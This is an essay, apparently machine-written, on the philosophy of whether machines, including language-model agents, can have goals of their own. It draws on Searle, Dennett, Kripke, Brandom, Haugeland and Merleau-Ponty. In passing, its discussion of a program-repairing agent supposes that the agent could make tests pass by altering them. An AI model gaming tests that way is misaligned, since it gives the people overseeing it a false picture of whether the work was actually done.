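# Whether AI agents can have goals of their own, grounded in bodily success and failure

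## What it would mean for a machine to have a goal of its own

Whether a machine can have goals of its own is a question in the philosophy of mind and action that has become practical for artificial intelligence. Hardly anyone doubts that people have goals, or that some machines behave as though they do, but there is disagreement about what, if anything, separates the two. One family of answers starts from the body. An animal that reaches for food and misses seems to fail by its own standard, because it goes hungry, while a machine that misses its target seems to fail only by a standard that its maker or user set.

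Four cases bring out most of what is at issue.

- A person reaches for a cup, misjudges the distance and closes her fingers on air. She reaches again, a little further.
- A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when its sensor reads below that and off when it reads above.
- A cleaning robot with a low battery drives back to its charger. If it misses the contacts, it backs away and tries again.
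- A language-model agent (a language model run in a loop in which it calls software tools, reads the results and chooses its next step) repairs a faulty program. It runs the program's tests, reads which ones fail, edits the code and repeats this until all the tests pass.

Whether the last two are agents, or only the means by which someone else acts, affects who is responsible when such systems harm or kill people. Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) addresses this question of responsibility. Whether they are agents also affects whether they have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats the pursuit of goals, in a minimal sense, as necessary for any interests that rest on agency, but not as enough to make those interests count morally.

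### Aboutness and the possibility of error

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the property of being about something or directed at something. A reach for a cup is directed at the cup in much the way that a belief about the rain is about the rain. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives beliefs, desires and intentions as examples of mental states with intentionality, and undirected anxiety as an example of one without it. The word is a little misleading, because intentions in the everyday sense are only one kind of intentional state.

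The *content* of a state or act is what it is about, stated so that it can be right or wrong, or met or unmet. The belief that it is raining is right if it is raining, and a reach for a cup is met if the hand closes on the cup. The two differ in what should change when there is a mismatch. A mistaken believer should change the belief, while someone who has missed the cup should move the hand.

Anything with content must be able to go wrong, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a drinks machine shows. An American quarter puts the machine into its accepting state, and so does a metal slug of the right size and weight. If that state is about quarters, the slug has produced a mistake. If whatever triggers the state counts as correct, the machine never errs, but only because the state is not about anything in particular and is just an effect of what went into the slot. Goals work the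 same way. If whatever a person's hand lands on counts as what she was reaching for, she cannot miss, and she was not reaching for anything in particular.

So content involves a *norm*, meaning any standard by which something can go well or badly, even if nobody has stated it as a rule.

### Original and derived intentionality

A road sign is about the bend ahead because engineers and drivers use it that way. Its intentionality, or aboutness, is *derived* from its makers and users. *Original* intentionality is aboutness that a system has in its own right, and the usual example is the driver's thought that there is a bend ahead.

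Searle thinks computers are like road signs in that any intentionality they appear to have lies in the minds of the people who program them and read their output. He says people describe an automatic door as "knowing" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", and he thinks such talk is no evidence that the door knows anything. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answered that any theory that implies this is false, and admitted that he was asserting this without argument. His one supporting remark is that a science of the mind that attributes beliefs to thermostats can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

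Searle does have an argument about programs. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. If the rules are good enough, the man's written answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program can never by itself produce understanding. He then puts the room inside a robot, where some of the incoming symbols come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move the limbs. The man is still only matching shapes. If this is right, giving a program sensors and arms does not give it anything to be right or wrong about, which would count against the charging robot having a goal of its own. Searle's opponents reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the system may understand what he does not. Searle answers that the man could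 memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that he is the whole system, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Searle allows that an artefact could have original intentionality. He thinks a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like a human one obviously would, and that whether a different chemistry could also produce it is an empirical question.

### Four conditions

A system must meet several conditions for a goal to count as its *own*, and a machine may meet only some of them.

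In this report, an *intrinsic goal* is one that meets four conditions. The first is a *standard of success*, meaning a fact about what counts as the activity succeeding that doesn't depend only on how an observer describes it. A stone that lodges halfway down a hill has not failed at anything. The second is *error sensitivity*, which means that the system itself detects that it is failing and changes what it does as a result. An arrow has a target but does not correct its course. The third is *determinate content*, a fact about which goal the system is pursuing among the several that fit its behaviour. The fourth is *ownership*, which means that the standard comes from the agent's own organisation or activity and is not merely assigned by someone else.

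The four demands come from literatures that mostly proceed separately, and no single author states them together. The second and fourth correspond to two questions in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026), which asks whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria of success come from the agent or from outside. Either can be present without the other. A thermostat responds to its distance from a target that someone else chose, while a sleeper breathing carbon monoxide is failing by her own body's standard and may not register it.

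| Case | Standard of success | Error sensitivity | Determinate content | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reaching for a cup | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Thermostat | Met, through its user | Met, minimally | Disputed | Not met |
| Robot returning to its charger | Met, through its designer | Met | Disputed | Disputed |
| Language-model agent repairing a program | Met, through its user | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

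The first row gives the ordinary view, but even that has opponents. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that judgments have a kind of content that exists only among people who hold one another to account.

What a thermostat's goal is about is in doubt. If a lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off while the room goes cold. The thermostat is then failing if its goal concerns the temperature of the room, but succeeding if its goal concerns the temperature of the sensor. The reason to prefer the first description comes from the people who want the room warm, not from anything in the device.

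It is debatable whether the charging robot's goal is its own. A flat battery stops everything the robot does, which looks something like starvation. But an engineer set the battery level at which it returns to charge, and a robot with a flat battery is still intact and will work again if someone plugs it in a week later. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance for an artificial agent would mean maintaining its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence.

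The language-model agent's sensitivity to error is disputed because the tests detect the error and the model only receives the result. This can't be the whole objection, since a person who reaches for a cup and misses also learns of her miss from outside, when she feels no cup between her fingers. The doubt must be about whether a failed test is a failure *for the agent* or just more text to process. The content of the agent's goal is also unclear. "Make the program work" and "make the tests pass" fit the same edits until the agent has a chance to pass by altering a test.

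In decision theory, an agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. Dung relies on this distinction when he describes planning, which requires a system to value an outcome because it makes a later one possible. The distinction describes how an agent's goals relate to one another, not where they came from, so it differs from the question of whether a goal is intrinsic. Checkmate is a chess program's final goal and taking the queen is an instrumental one, but programmers chose checkmate. When a person reaches for a cup in order to drink, reaching is an instrumental goal that is still the person's own.

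In machine learning, *intrinsic motivation* is a family of training methods in which the system computes its own reward, often for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. This lets it explore without anyone scoring each attempt, although the designers still choose the reward formula. Rafiee and Sutton count these methods as a move towards evaluation centred on the agent, but they hold that no system yet has a standard that arises from its own organisation.

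### Original agency

The distinction between original and derived also applies to action. As Berkich (2018) describes it in *Machine Intentions*, a machine's agency, given its design specification, is at most derived from the original agency of its designer, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts with an android that an operator controls moment by moment. Nobody would credit the android with the pranks it carries out, since they are the operator's pranks. Does it change anything if a programmer writes the instructions in advance and walks away?

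Two cases are meant to show that a machine can carry out a task, and even learn, without having a goal of its own. In the first, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens the door of his shack. If it kills the postman, Ted belongs in a secure hospital, not the device. In the second, Ted builds an armed robot that patrols his yard, compares faces with a stored list of friends and shoots strangers. The robot also learns. Whenever Ted opens the door and talks to someone in a normal tone, it adds that person to the list, so the regular postman is safe. One day a substitute postman walks into the yard, and the robot kills him without any malfunction. Ted is still sent to the hospital, and the robot is scrapped.

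The argument then runs as follows.

1. Every agent must have original agency.
2. Whatever someone has designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Whatever has only derived agency lacks original agency.
4. Every machine must have been designed and programmed.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

A machine designed by another machine still has derived agency, but derived through two steps instead of one. The agency of a machine that learned through reward and punishment, or through directed evolution, is also derived, because it comes from whoever did the rewarding, punishing or directing. The designer also gets the credit for any behaviour of the machine that comes as a surprise.

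The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. The two cases about Ted support that premise by drawing on judgments about whom to lock up, and blame is a poor guide to whether something has goals. Suppose Ted had trained a guard dog that killed the substitute postman. Ted would still be to blame, but few people would conclude that the dog had no goals. Searle, for one, finds it natural to ascribe intentionality to dogs. The example is especially damaging to the argument because a guard dog is the product of generations of directed breeding and of training by reward and punishment, exactly the origins that were supposed to leave a machine with nothing of its own.

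A defender can answer that the dog was hungry and afraid before anyone trained it, and that Ted's training worked on concerns it already had, whereas the robot had no concerns for its programming to work on. That may be right, but the defender has then replaced the claim that being designed rules out original agency with a claim about what a system has at stake before anyone instructs it. The second premise also goes well beyond Searle, who would credit a manufactured nervous system with original intentionality. People would have designed that nervous system, and if they also programmed it, it would have only derived agency under the premise.

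Berkich is more cautious in his own 2018 essay. He is responding to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that computers cannot act, because acting takes intentions, intentions take thoughts of the form "I shall do this", and no amount of information processing yields the first-person perspective that such thoughts need. Berkich replies that this standard is too demanding even for people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree without first thinking about himself. On a less demanding account, which Berkich takes from Donald Davidson, someone acts with an intention when a favourable attitude towards a result, together with a belief that the action will bring it about, causes the action in the right way. He thinks the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity come close to this, if only in the crudest form, because they mapped the ground in front of them, compared routes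 and picked one, using information that no programmer had supplied. But mission control chose where they were going. The rovers are good evidence that a machine can work out how to reach a goal, but they don't show whether it can have a goal of its own.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, on which all of this depends. He thinks that nothing, including people, has original intentionality, and that to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways that others can usefully interpret in those terms.

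He then imagines the drinks machine being shipped to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was struck from the same metal blanks as the American quarter. The local soft-drink company installs the machine because it accepts that coin. Nothing inside it has changed, but the state that used to count as correctly detecting an American quarter now counts as correctly detecting a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter now counts as a fake coin. So what the state is about depends on the job somebody has found for the machine.

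Most philosophers accept that a drinks machine has only derived intentionality, but deny that the same is true of themselves. Dennett challenges them with a thought experiment in which you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a large robot around it to keep you safe until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers nobody foresaw, bargain with rival robots and set itself projects that may take decades. Some of these projects may go against your interests. Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot's goals are really yours. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes. The same reasoning would then imply that your own goals really belong to your genes.

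The weak point in Dennett's argument is that genes have no purposes to pass on. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he maintains that biologists work out what an organ is for just as engineers work out what a part of an unfamiliar machine is for. A believer in original intentionality can use his concession against him. If no one with a purpose directed evolution, humans did not get their goals from anyone, whereas the robot did. This reply preserves the distinction between human and robot goals, but it implies that two physically identical creatures would differ in whether their goals are their own merely because one of them had a maker.

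Dennett's position also has a drawback. He holds that when two interpretations of a system fit everything it does equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. That is easy to accept for the thermostat with a lamp under it, and perhaps for the language-model agent before it has had a chance to alter a test, but it is much harder to accept for our own thoughts.

On Dennett's view, only some systems have goals. Dung, who adopts this view for goals in the minimal sense, points out that the patterns that make an interpretation useful are objective features of behaviour. A chess program has goals on this test, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. The view does not separate people from machines by whether their goals are their own. The person at the table and the robot at its charger differ in how much of their behaviour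 talk of goals helps to explain, and asking whose goals they really are adds nothing.

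## The argument that success and failure need a community

Dennett holds that what a system is trying to do depends on how others can usefully interpret it. Another group of philosophers agrees that a standard of success requires more than one party, but they think the others must correct the agent and be open to correction by it. On their view, an onlooker may describe a solitary creature as hitting or missing a target, but nothing about the creature determines what counts as a hit. If they are right, an individual body cannot supply the standard for any goal, so giving a machine limbs and something to lose would bring it no closer to having goals of its own.

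### Plus and quus

The argument begins with arithmetic, where it seems clearest what counts as a mistake. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write the even numbers by adding two. When the teacher asks him to carry on past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil insists he is going on as before. Perhaps he took the instruction to mean "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on". All his exercises stopped short of 1000, so they fit his reading as well as the teacher's. If the teacher explains what "as before" means, the pupil can misread the explanation too.

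Saul Kripke turned this into a more general puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that until now you have been using "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls *quus*:

- if x and y are both smaller than 57, then x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

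Every sum you have done before has the same answer under both functions. If you meant quus all along, you should have answered 5, and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic asks what fact about you rules out your having meant quus, though he doesn't believe that you did.

Your disposition to answer in a certain way is the obvious candidate for what makes it true that you meant addition by "plus". If anyone had asked you yesterday for 68 plus 57, you would have said 125. Kripke objects that even a complete list of what you would say leaves out what you *should* say. Your dispositions are also finite, whereas addition covers numbers too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. And people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, and her dispositions determine what she means, then she is correctly computing some other function, not adding badly.

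Kripke concludes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about a person considered alone makes her someone who adds. Other people say she means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough for them to treat the exceptions as slips. On the usual reading of Wittgenstein, which de Pinedo García (2020) describes in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, communities create the difference between an action seeming right to the agent and being right. Without that difference, the agent would be like a drinks machine for which anything that triggers it counts as a correct coin.

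### Which movement was the mistake?

Robert Brandom extends the argument from arithmetic to everything people do that can be correct or incorrect. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he first argues that some actions must be correct or incorrect in practice before anyone states a rule or has one in mind. This is because a rule can itself be applied correctly or incorrectly. "Pick the cup up by its handle" helps only someone who can tell what counts as a handle. If telling that requires a second rule, then applying the second rule requires a third, and the regress never ends.

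This regress is mainly a problem for the idea that a machine has a goal because its program contains a sentence stating one. It has little effect on the idea that goals begin in bodily activity, which doesn't assume that reaching for a cup involves consulting a rule.

Brandom's *gerrymandering* argument is an objection to the idea that correctness in practice is just regularity, so that a mistake is a departure from what someone usually does. He argues that the same behaviour fits many patterns, and that which acts count as mistakes depends on the pattern chosen, much as an election result can depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose the person at the table has reached for a cup a hundred times. She got hold of it 97 times, and the other three times she misjudged the distance in dim light and her hand closed on air. If the pattern is that her hand goes to the cup, those three reaches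 were mistakes. But all hundred reaches fit the pattern that her hand goes to where the cup looks to be, and by that standard she has never made a mistake. They also fit the pattern that her hand goes to the cup in good light and stops short of it in dim light. By that standard, if she gets hold of the cup in dim light tonight, she makes a mistake.

Her corrections don't obviously show what she is trying to do. After a miss she reaches a little further, but this only adds another movement to the record. She may be reaching until she grips the cup, or until her fingers meet something solid.

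David Lewis replied to Kripke in 1983 that some candidates are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone does with them, and that addition is more natural than quus. The same reply works against the pattern about dim light, which is plainly contrived. It helps less in choosing between the cup and the place where the cup looks to be, because neither is contrived, and whether she has ever missed depends on which one is her target.

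### Keeping score

Brandom's own answer starts from the way people treat one another. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, describes it in layers, with *commitments* and *entitlements* (roughly, obligations and permissions) at the top. A person has these because others treat her as having them. Undertaking a commitment means allowing others to hold you to it, and attributing one to somebody means being ready to sanction her if she doesn't live up to it.

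Suppose Anna tells Ben that she will fetch the blue cup. Ben then counts her as committed to bringing it, and as no longer entitled to say that it is broken beyond use. If she brings a glass instead, she has failed by a standard that she authorized Ben to apply. Brandom calls this *deontic scorekeeping* (deontic means concerning duties), because each person keeps a record of what everyone is committed and entitled to, and updates it after each remark or action.

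The sanctions can be crude. Brandom imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree, and who beat anyone who enters without one. Lauer points out that such punishment needs no prior idea of a rule, because it can be simple conditioning that makes the behaviour less likely next time. But a sanction can also change what the offender may do next. Someone who enters without a leaf might lose the right to attend a festival. That penalty makes sense only within the practice, just as missing a turn for breaking a rule makes sense only within a game.

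The theory also has to explain how everyone can be wrong at once. Lauer contrasts claims about the world with greetings and folk dances, where whatever everyone agrees on is correct. Brandom explains this by the differences between people's records. Suppose Anna says that the liquid in a bottle is safe to drink, and Ben knows that it is bleach. Ben can report that she has said *of the bleach* that it is safe, although she wouldn't put it that way. So he distinguishes between what she thinks she has committed herself to and what, in his view, she has actually committed herself to. Everyone can draw this distinction about everyone else, and no one's record is final, including the majority's.

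Lauer thinks the scorekeeping that Brandom describes in the first part of his book is not enough to produce claims about the world. A move in chess changes what both players may do next, but it is neither true nor false. Adding objects and bodily skill doesn't produce claims either, because a footballer who passes to a running teammate hasn't asserted anything. But Lauer's objection is about assertion, and having a goal may require less, since an intercepted pass has failed even though nobody said anything false.

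### Haugeland's conformists and computers that don't care

The philosopher John Haugeland, who introduced the distinction between original and derived intentionality, describes a much simpler community. Its members have no language or thoughts, but they tend to imitate one another, encourage imitation and suppress variation. Such a group will settle into shared ways of doing things, and pressure from its members will maintain them. Lauer is willing to call the results norms of a kind, but he sees nothing in the description to distinguish this community from a flock of hens keeping up its pecking order. The community also can't be wrong as a whole, because whatever all its members do counts as correct.

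Suppose the conformists all close their hands a few centimetres short of the cup and correct anyone who does otherwise. Gripping the cup would then count as a mistake. But they would all go thirsty, which looks like a failure regardless of what they agree on.

Haugeland's later view gives more weight both to the world and to the individual. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he says that asking how anything can be about anything means asking how the things themselves can determine whether we get them right or wrong. His main example is science. Scientists use experimental skills to produce results, and their laws allow only some of the possible results, so the results can conflict with the laws. Someone who didn't "give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Caring about them usually means working to resolve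 them, but occasionally it means facing the possibility that the whole theory must be abandoned. Haugeland thinks the distinctively human kind of original intentionality depends on at least some people being able to face that possibility.

He had complained much earlier that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains the remark by saying that a computer has no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish, so it misses what guilt, shame or embarrassment contributes to the meaning of a story.

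Haugeland gives Pagondiotis a different reason. The moon follows a rule only in the sense that its motion fits one. A computer does more, because it reliably carries out whatever rules someone gives it in a suitable code. A person can also refuse to follow a rule. A computer can put one program ahead of another, but it can't refuse to run the one with the highest priority. Haugeland himself raises the possibility that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule. He calls this "absurd, and even vile" but gives no argument against it.

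Haugeland's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with his support, in the same interview, for the reply to Searle's Chinese room that any understanding would belong to the whole system. By the same reasoning, a processor's inability to refuse an instruction doesn't show that the whole system can't refuse a request, just as a neuron's inability to refuse to fire doesn't show that a person can't. Haugeland may still be right that nothing matters to a computer, but the fact that it follows its program doesn't establish this.

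His account of skill counts against the need for a community. He argues that getting better at riding a bicycle would make no sense "if the world didn't render a verdict in the form of success or failure". A community may teach people to ride, but it doesn't decide whether they fall off.

### Does the community escape the argument?

Anna's neighbours have corrected her reach for the cup a few times. Their corrections are also a finite set of performances, so they fit both the norm "take hold of the cup" and the norm "take hold of the cup until the end of this year, and from then on close your hand beside it". A whole community might have meant quus. The essay *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) raises this problem for Brandom, arguing that no amount of behaviour, or of dispositions to behave, picks out one determinate norm. If Brandom identifies people's attitudes by what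 they are about, he assumes what he set out to explain. Using behaviour alone would avoid that assumption, but the behaviour would fit the contrived norms as well as the ordinary ones.

Kripke can avoid part of this difficulty because he describes only when people feel entitled to say that somebody means addition. He doesn't claim that the community's dispositions make an answer true. But he must then accept that there is no further fact about what she means, or about what the community means.

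Brandom anticipates the difficulty too. He rejects theories that reduce correctness to what a community is disposed to accept, and he thinks it a fiction that a community delivers verdicts as a single person would. He therefore stops trying to explain norms in non-normative terms. People correct one another, their corrections can themselves be correct or incorrect, and so on, with norms "all the way down". According to Lauer, the best version of this position dissolves the problem without solving it. Participants in a practice have to see it in terms of what is correct, an observer who only describes it from outside sees only regularities, and neither view can replace the other.

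Brandom can reasonably stop there, but doing so weakens his case against the individual. If he may describe a community from the start as getting things right and wrong, someone else may describe a person reaching for a cup, or a frog snapping at a fly, in the same way. The gerrymandering argument applies to groups as much as to individuals. Brandom therefore needs another reason to treat them differently, and the best candidate is that an individual can't tell being right from seeming right.

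### Correcting oneself

Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Self-correction would be worthless if it always worked this way. But when a person reaches for a cup and misses, she learns of her mistake from the cup's position, which doesn't depend on what she thinks of it. Her hand seemed to her to be going to the right place, and the cup wasn't there. So there is a difference for her between seeming right and being right, even without other people.

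Feeling no cup does not by itself determine what she was trying to get. It might have been the cup, the tea in it or just something to hold. So self-correction meets the demand for error sensitivity better than the demand for determinate content. A neighbour's corrections leave a similar uncertainty, but they can be richer because the neighbour can ask her what she was doing. They can also reveal failures that her own activity never would. If she picks up Ben's cup by mistake and enjoys the tea, nothing she sees or feels will indicate a failure, and her thirst will be quenched. Her action is a mistake only because of Ben, or at least because of the practice of owning cups.

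De Pinedo García says he used to think that norms need a community, but he now thinks they don't. He defended the earlier view in work with Manuel Heras-Escribano, including *Are Affordances Normative?* (2016). *Affordances* are the possibilities for action that an animal's surroundings offer it, such as perching on a branch. The two argued that affordances have no criteria of correctness, and that an animal's use of them becomes normative only when someone evaluates it within a social practice. In an earlier paper with Jason Noble, they had objected that a solitary organism's norms would be private, so nothing would separate what is correct from what seems correct to the organism.

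De Pinedo García explains his change of mind with the example of Robinson Crusoe, who keeps making plans on his island and can notice when he fails to keep them. Someone who decides to drink less beer can likewise notice a slip when nobody is watching. Crusoe's case isn't decisive, since he grew up among other people and may have learned from them that he could be wrong. Kripke allows that Crusoe follows rules, but says that when we describe him this way, we take him into our community. De Pinedo García therefore adds that Wittgenstein's target was a rule that only one agent *could* follow. This leaves room for a rule that one agent happens to follow alone, provided that another agent in a similar position could act in a similar way to advance towards its goals.

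This removes the objection that a solitary norm must be a private one, but it doesn't explain where solitary norms come from. It relies on the idea of an agent advancing towards its goals, and whether a solitary creature has goals is what is in dispute. De Pinedo García's comparison of a frog with a toaster gives better support. A power surge is bad for the toaster only in the sense that its owner may have to buy a new one. A frog that never catches a fly dies, even if nobody is watching. He thinks we judge the frog's movements as better or worse because catching flies matters to the frog, rather than the other way round.

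He argues that to describe something as an agent is already to evaluate what it does, and that such evaluation serves a different purpose from description and prediction. He does not conclude that biology has discovered a special class of normative facts, but he also denies that the evaluation is a convenient fiction. This position is hard to maintain, because if the frog's failure doesn't depend on anyone's judging it, some fact about the frog seems to make the judgment appropriate.

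Part of the disagreement over *non-social normativity* is about what "norm" means. For Heras-Escribano, a norm is something an agent can be held to, and it would make little sense to reproach a frog. If a norm is any standard by which something can go well or badly, a frog can have one even if nobody can criticize it. De Pinedo García worries that this definition is too weak to separate living things from everything else, since conditions can be better or worse for a toaster too. The substantive question is why a bad outcome for the frog should count as failure for the frog itself.

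### What Brandom allows to feedback, and asks of machines

Brandom thinks creatures without language can do more than react to their surroundings. In chapter 6 of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he takes from the American pragmatists the idea that the most basic kind of directedness at objects is a sentient creature's skilful dealing with its world. The creature perceives something, acts, assesses the result and acts again. A person reaching a second time for a cup is doing this, and a description of her activity has to mention the cup because the cup guides what she does.

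So Brandom grants this feedback-governed activity a *practical intentionality*, though not the content of a judgment. A parrot may learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but it doesn't treat this as a reason to say that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green. In his view, only someone who can give and ask for reasons makes a claim, and that again involves commitments, entitlements and other people.

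The concession creates a difficulty for Brandom's gerrymandering argument. If feedback directs the reach at the cup, and not merely at where the cup appears to be, something other than a community determines what the reach is directed at. Brandom could say that a language user who interprets the reach supplies the more exact description. But then the reach would depend partly on its interpreter for its directedness, much as it does for Dennett.

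In Chapter 3 of the same book, Brandom says the important question about artificial intelligence is whether a machine can do what anyone must do to say something, not whether its inner workings resemble a mind's. The case for artificial intelligence would succeed if the ability to use language could be broken down into simpler abilities, each of which a creature or device without language could have, and if an algorithm could put them back together. He compares this to long division, which a pupil can do by combining multiplication and subtraction in the right order.

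Brandom doubts that a machine can build language from simpler abilities. When Anna learns that the blue cup is cracked, she has to stop believing that it will hold tea, but she can leave her beliefs about the weather alone. She also has to ignore endless contrived facts, such as that the cup is now older than the latest discovery of a crack. He argues that a creature without language can't even pick out most of these facts, so the ability to ignore the right ones can't be among the simpler abilities. He contrasts assembly by algorithm with training, in which a teacher responds to what a particular pupil does and relies on the pupil to respond suitably. His argument is therefore stronger against a machine that engineers assemble from abilities specified in advance than against one that learns its abilities. It is a separate question whether language models, which learn from what people have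 written, take part in holding anyone to account.

To pass Brandom's test, a machine would need to undertake commitments and answer for them. It would not need a particular kind of body, or anything to lose. On this account, a program that could only converse might be capable of having aims in the full sense, while a robot that skilfully found its way back to its charger would have practical intentionality at most.

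### Directed at something, but without content

Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, in *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), accept Brandom's view that content depends on social practices, but reject the assumption that everything directed at something has content. They argue that animals and infants have a more basic *ur-intentionality*. Evolution has shaped them to respond to certain things, so their activity has targets, but it doesn't represent those targets as being any particular way. Content appears only when creatures that already have this directedness develop shared practices with public standards of truth, so the community doesn't have to create directedness from nothing.

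When a frog in its natural surroundings snaps at a small dark thing, for example, that thing is a fly and also food. A philosopher who thinks the frog's state has content must say whether it is about a small dark thing, a fly or food. Hutto and Satne can instead say that the frog is directed at the thing in front of it, and that there is no further fact about how it represents that thing.

Hutto and Satne use "content" more strictly than does the idea that a reach has content because it can be met or unmet. For them, content requires conditions of truth or accuracy, so a frog can miss its target without having represented anything falsely. Ur-intentionality offers the standard of success that a goal of one's own requires, but leaves much of the content undetermined. This works when the rival descriptions apply to the same thing, as "fly" and "food" usually do, but is less satisfactory when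 they apply to different things. A thermostat with a lamp under it can't keep both the room and its sensor at 20 degrees, and a hand that reaches the place where the cup appears to be may not reach the cup. If there is a fact about which of these counts as success, the activity's target must already be fairly determinate, even if the agent doesn't represent it in any particular way.

In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (2015), a reply to Hutto and Satne, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld agree that there can be directedness without content. Hutto and Satne explain an animal's targets largely by its evolutionary past, while Kiverstein and Rietveld start from an individual's present skill in responding to the affordances that matter to it in a particular situation. They also think skill explains more of human thought than Hutto and Satne allow, so some of what people usually count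 as higher thought may not need content either. Human skills develop within shared practices, and a cook or a carpenter can be sensitive to what a situation requires without making a judgment about it. Carl Sachs, who separates the intentionality of judgment from that of the living body, likewise treats the bodily kind as more than a preliminary to language.

On Kiverstein and Rietveld's account, the person at the table feels that her grip on the situation is not yet right and moves to improve it. She does this without first missing the cup and then comparing the result with a rule.

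## The phenomenological account of success and failure in bodily skill

The idea that someone can feel a poor grip and improve it without consulting a rule comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. His *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) belongs to phenomenology, a tradition that describes experience as people live through it before theorizing about its causes. He thought a careful description of movement would reveal a standard of success in the movement itself, one that doesn't depend on the judgment of the person moving or anyone watching.

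### Readiness and grip

According to Merleau-Ponty, a person is usually aware of her body as ready for some task, and only occasionally as an object with a position in space. A woman with a long feather in her hat keeps it clear of door frames without measuring anything. A typist can hit the right keys even if she can't say where each letter is. When someone at a desk reaches for the telephone, her back straightens and her legs tense without her planning each movement separately.

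Merleau-Ponty calls the directedness of such activity *motor intentionality*. He places it between reflexes, which happen to people, and movements that carry out a plan they have in mind. He explains the term very little and, according to Jackson (2017) in *Maurice Merleau‐Ponty's concept of motor intentionality*, uses it only a handful of times in the book, so interpreters have to work largely from his examples.

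Merleau-Ponty's standard of success comes from what his English-speaking readers call *maximal grip*. Every picture in a gallery has a best viewing distance. Visitors who stand too close lose the composition, and those who stand too far away lose the detail. They step backwards or forwards until the picture looks right, usually without deciding to. Merleau-Ponty thinks people handle things in the same way, shifting their fingers on a cup until the hold is secure. They feel a tension while the grip is poor, and the movement that improves the grip relieves it.

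This tension has a direction, so it can guide a movement before anything has gone wrong. It also lets Merleau-Ponty answer Brandom's gerrymandering argument. He can say that the hundred reaches for a cup are ambiguous only to an observer, because some of them felt wrong in a particular way to the person reaching.

But the feeling can't be the whole standard. A drunk man may feel that he has a firm hold on a glass that is already slipping. If feeling secure were enough for success, seeming right and being right would again be the same. In Merleau-Ponty's own description of a good grip, a person's movements must also get the responses they expect from the world, which here means that the glass must stay in the hand.

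### Grasping and pointing

Merleau-Ponty's main evidence that this kind of directedness differs from thought is the case of Johann Schneider, a German soldier who suffered a brain injury in June 1915, aged 24. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him from 1916. Schneider could swat a mosquito that was biting him, but he couldn't point to the bite. He could point to his nose on request only if they let him take hold of it. If they told him to stop just short, he couldn't make the movement at all. Yet he earned his living as a leather worker and could sew a wallet.

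If the same knowledge of where his nose was had guided both grasping and pointing, Schneider should have been able to do both or neither. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a person can know where something is in more than one way. He also thought that a grasp depends on its end from the start, because Schneider could not begin the movement when he was not allowed to take hold of his nose.

Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, takes Schneider's experience to be a kind of pure motor intentionality. Jackson thinks the opposite. Merleau-Ponty writes that Schneider lacked neither movement nor thought, and she takes this to mean that he lacked motor intentionality. On her reading, even Schneider's grasping was abnormal. He couldn't pretend to comb his hair, for example, unless he had a comb or pretended to be holding a mirror. He could give a mock salute only by swinging his arm until his hand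 happened to end up near his forehead. Healthy people can both respond to a situation and set up a new one, and Jackson argues that these two powers had become separated in Schneider. She also cites Merleau-Ponty's warning that illness changes a patient's whole way of living, so whatever a patient can still do may be a substitute for the healthy ability rather than a surviving piece of it.

The facts of the case are also in doubt. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg argued in 2003 that Gelb and Goldstein had largely found what their theory led them to expect, with Schneider's cooperation. If he is right, the contrast between grasping and pointing may be due more to the examinations than to the injury. Researchers still disagree about what the injury was, and the case alone is weak evidence.

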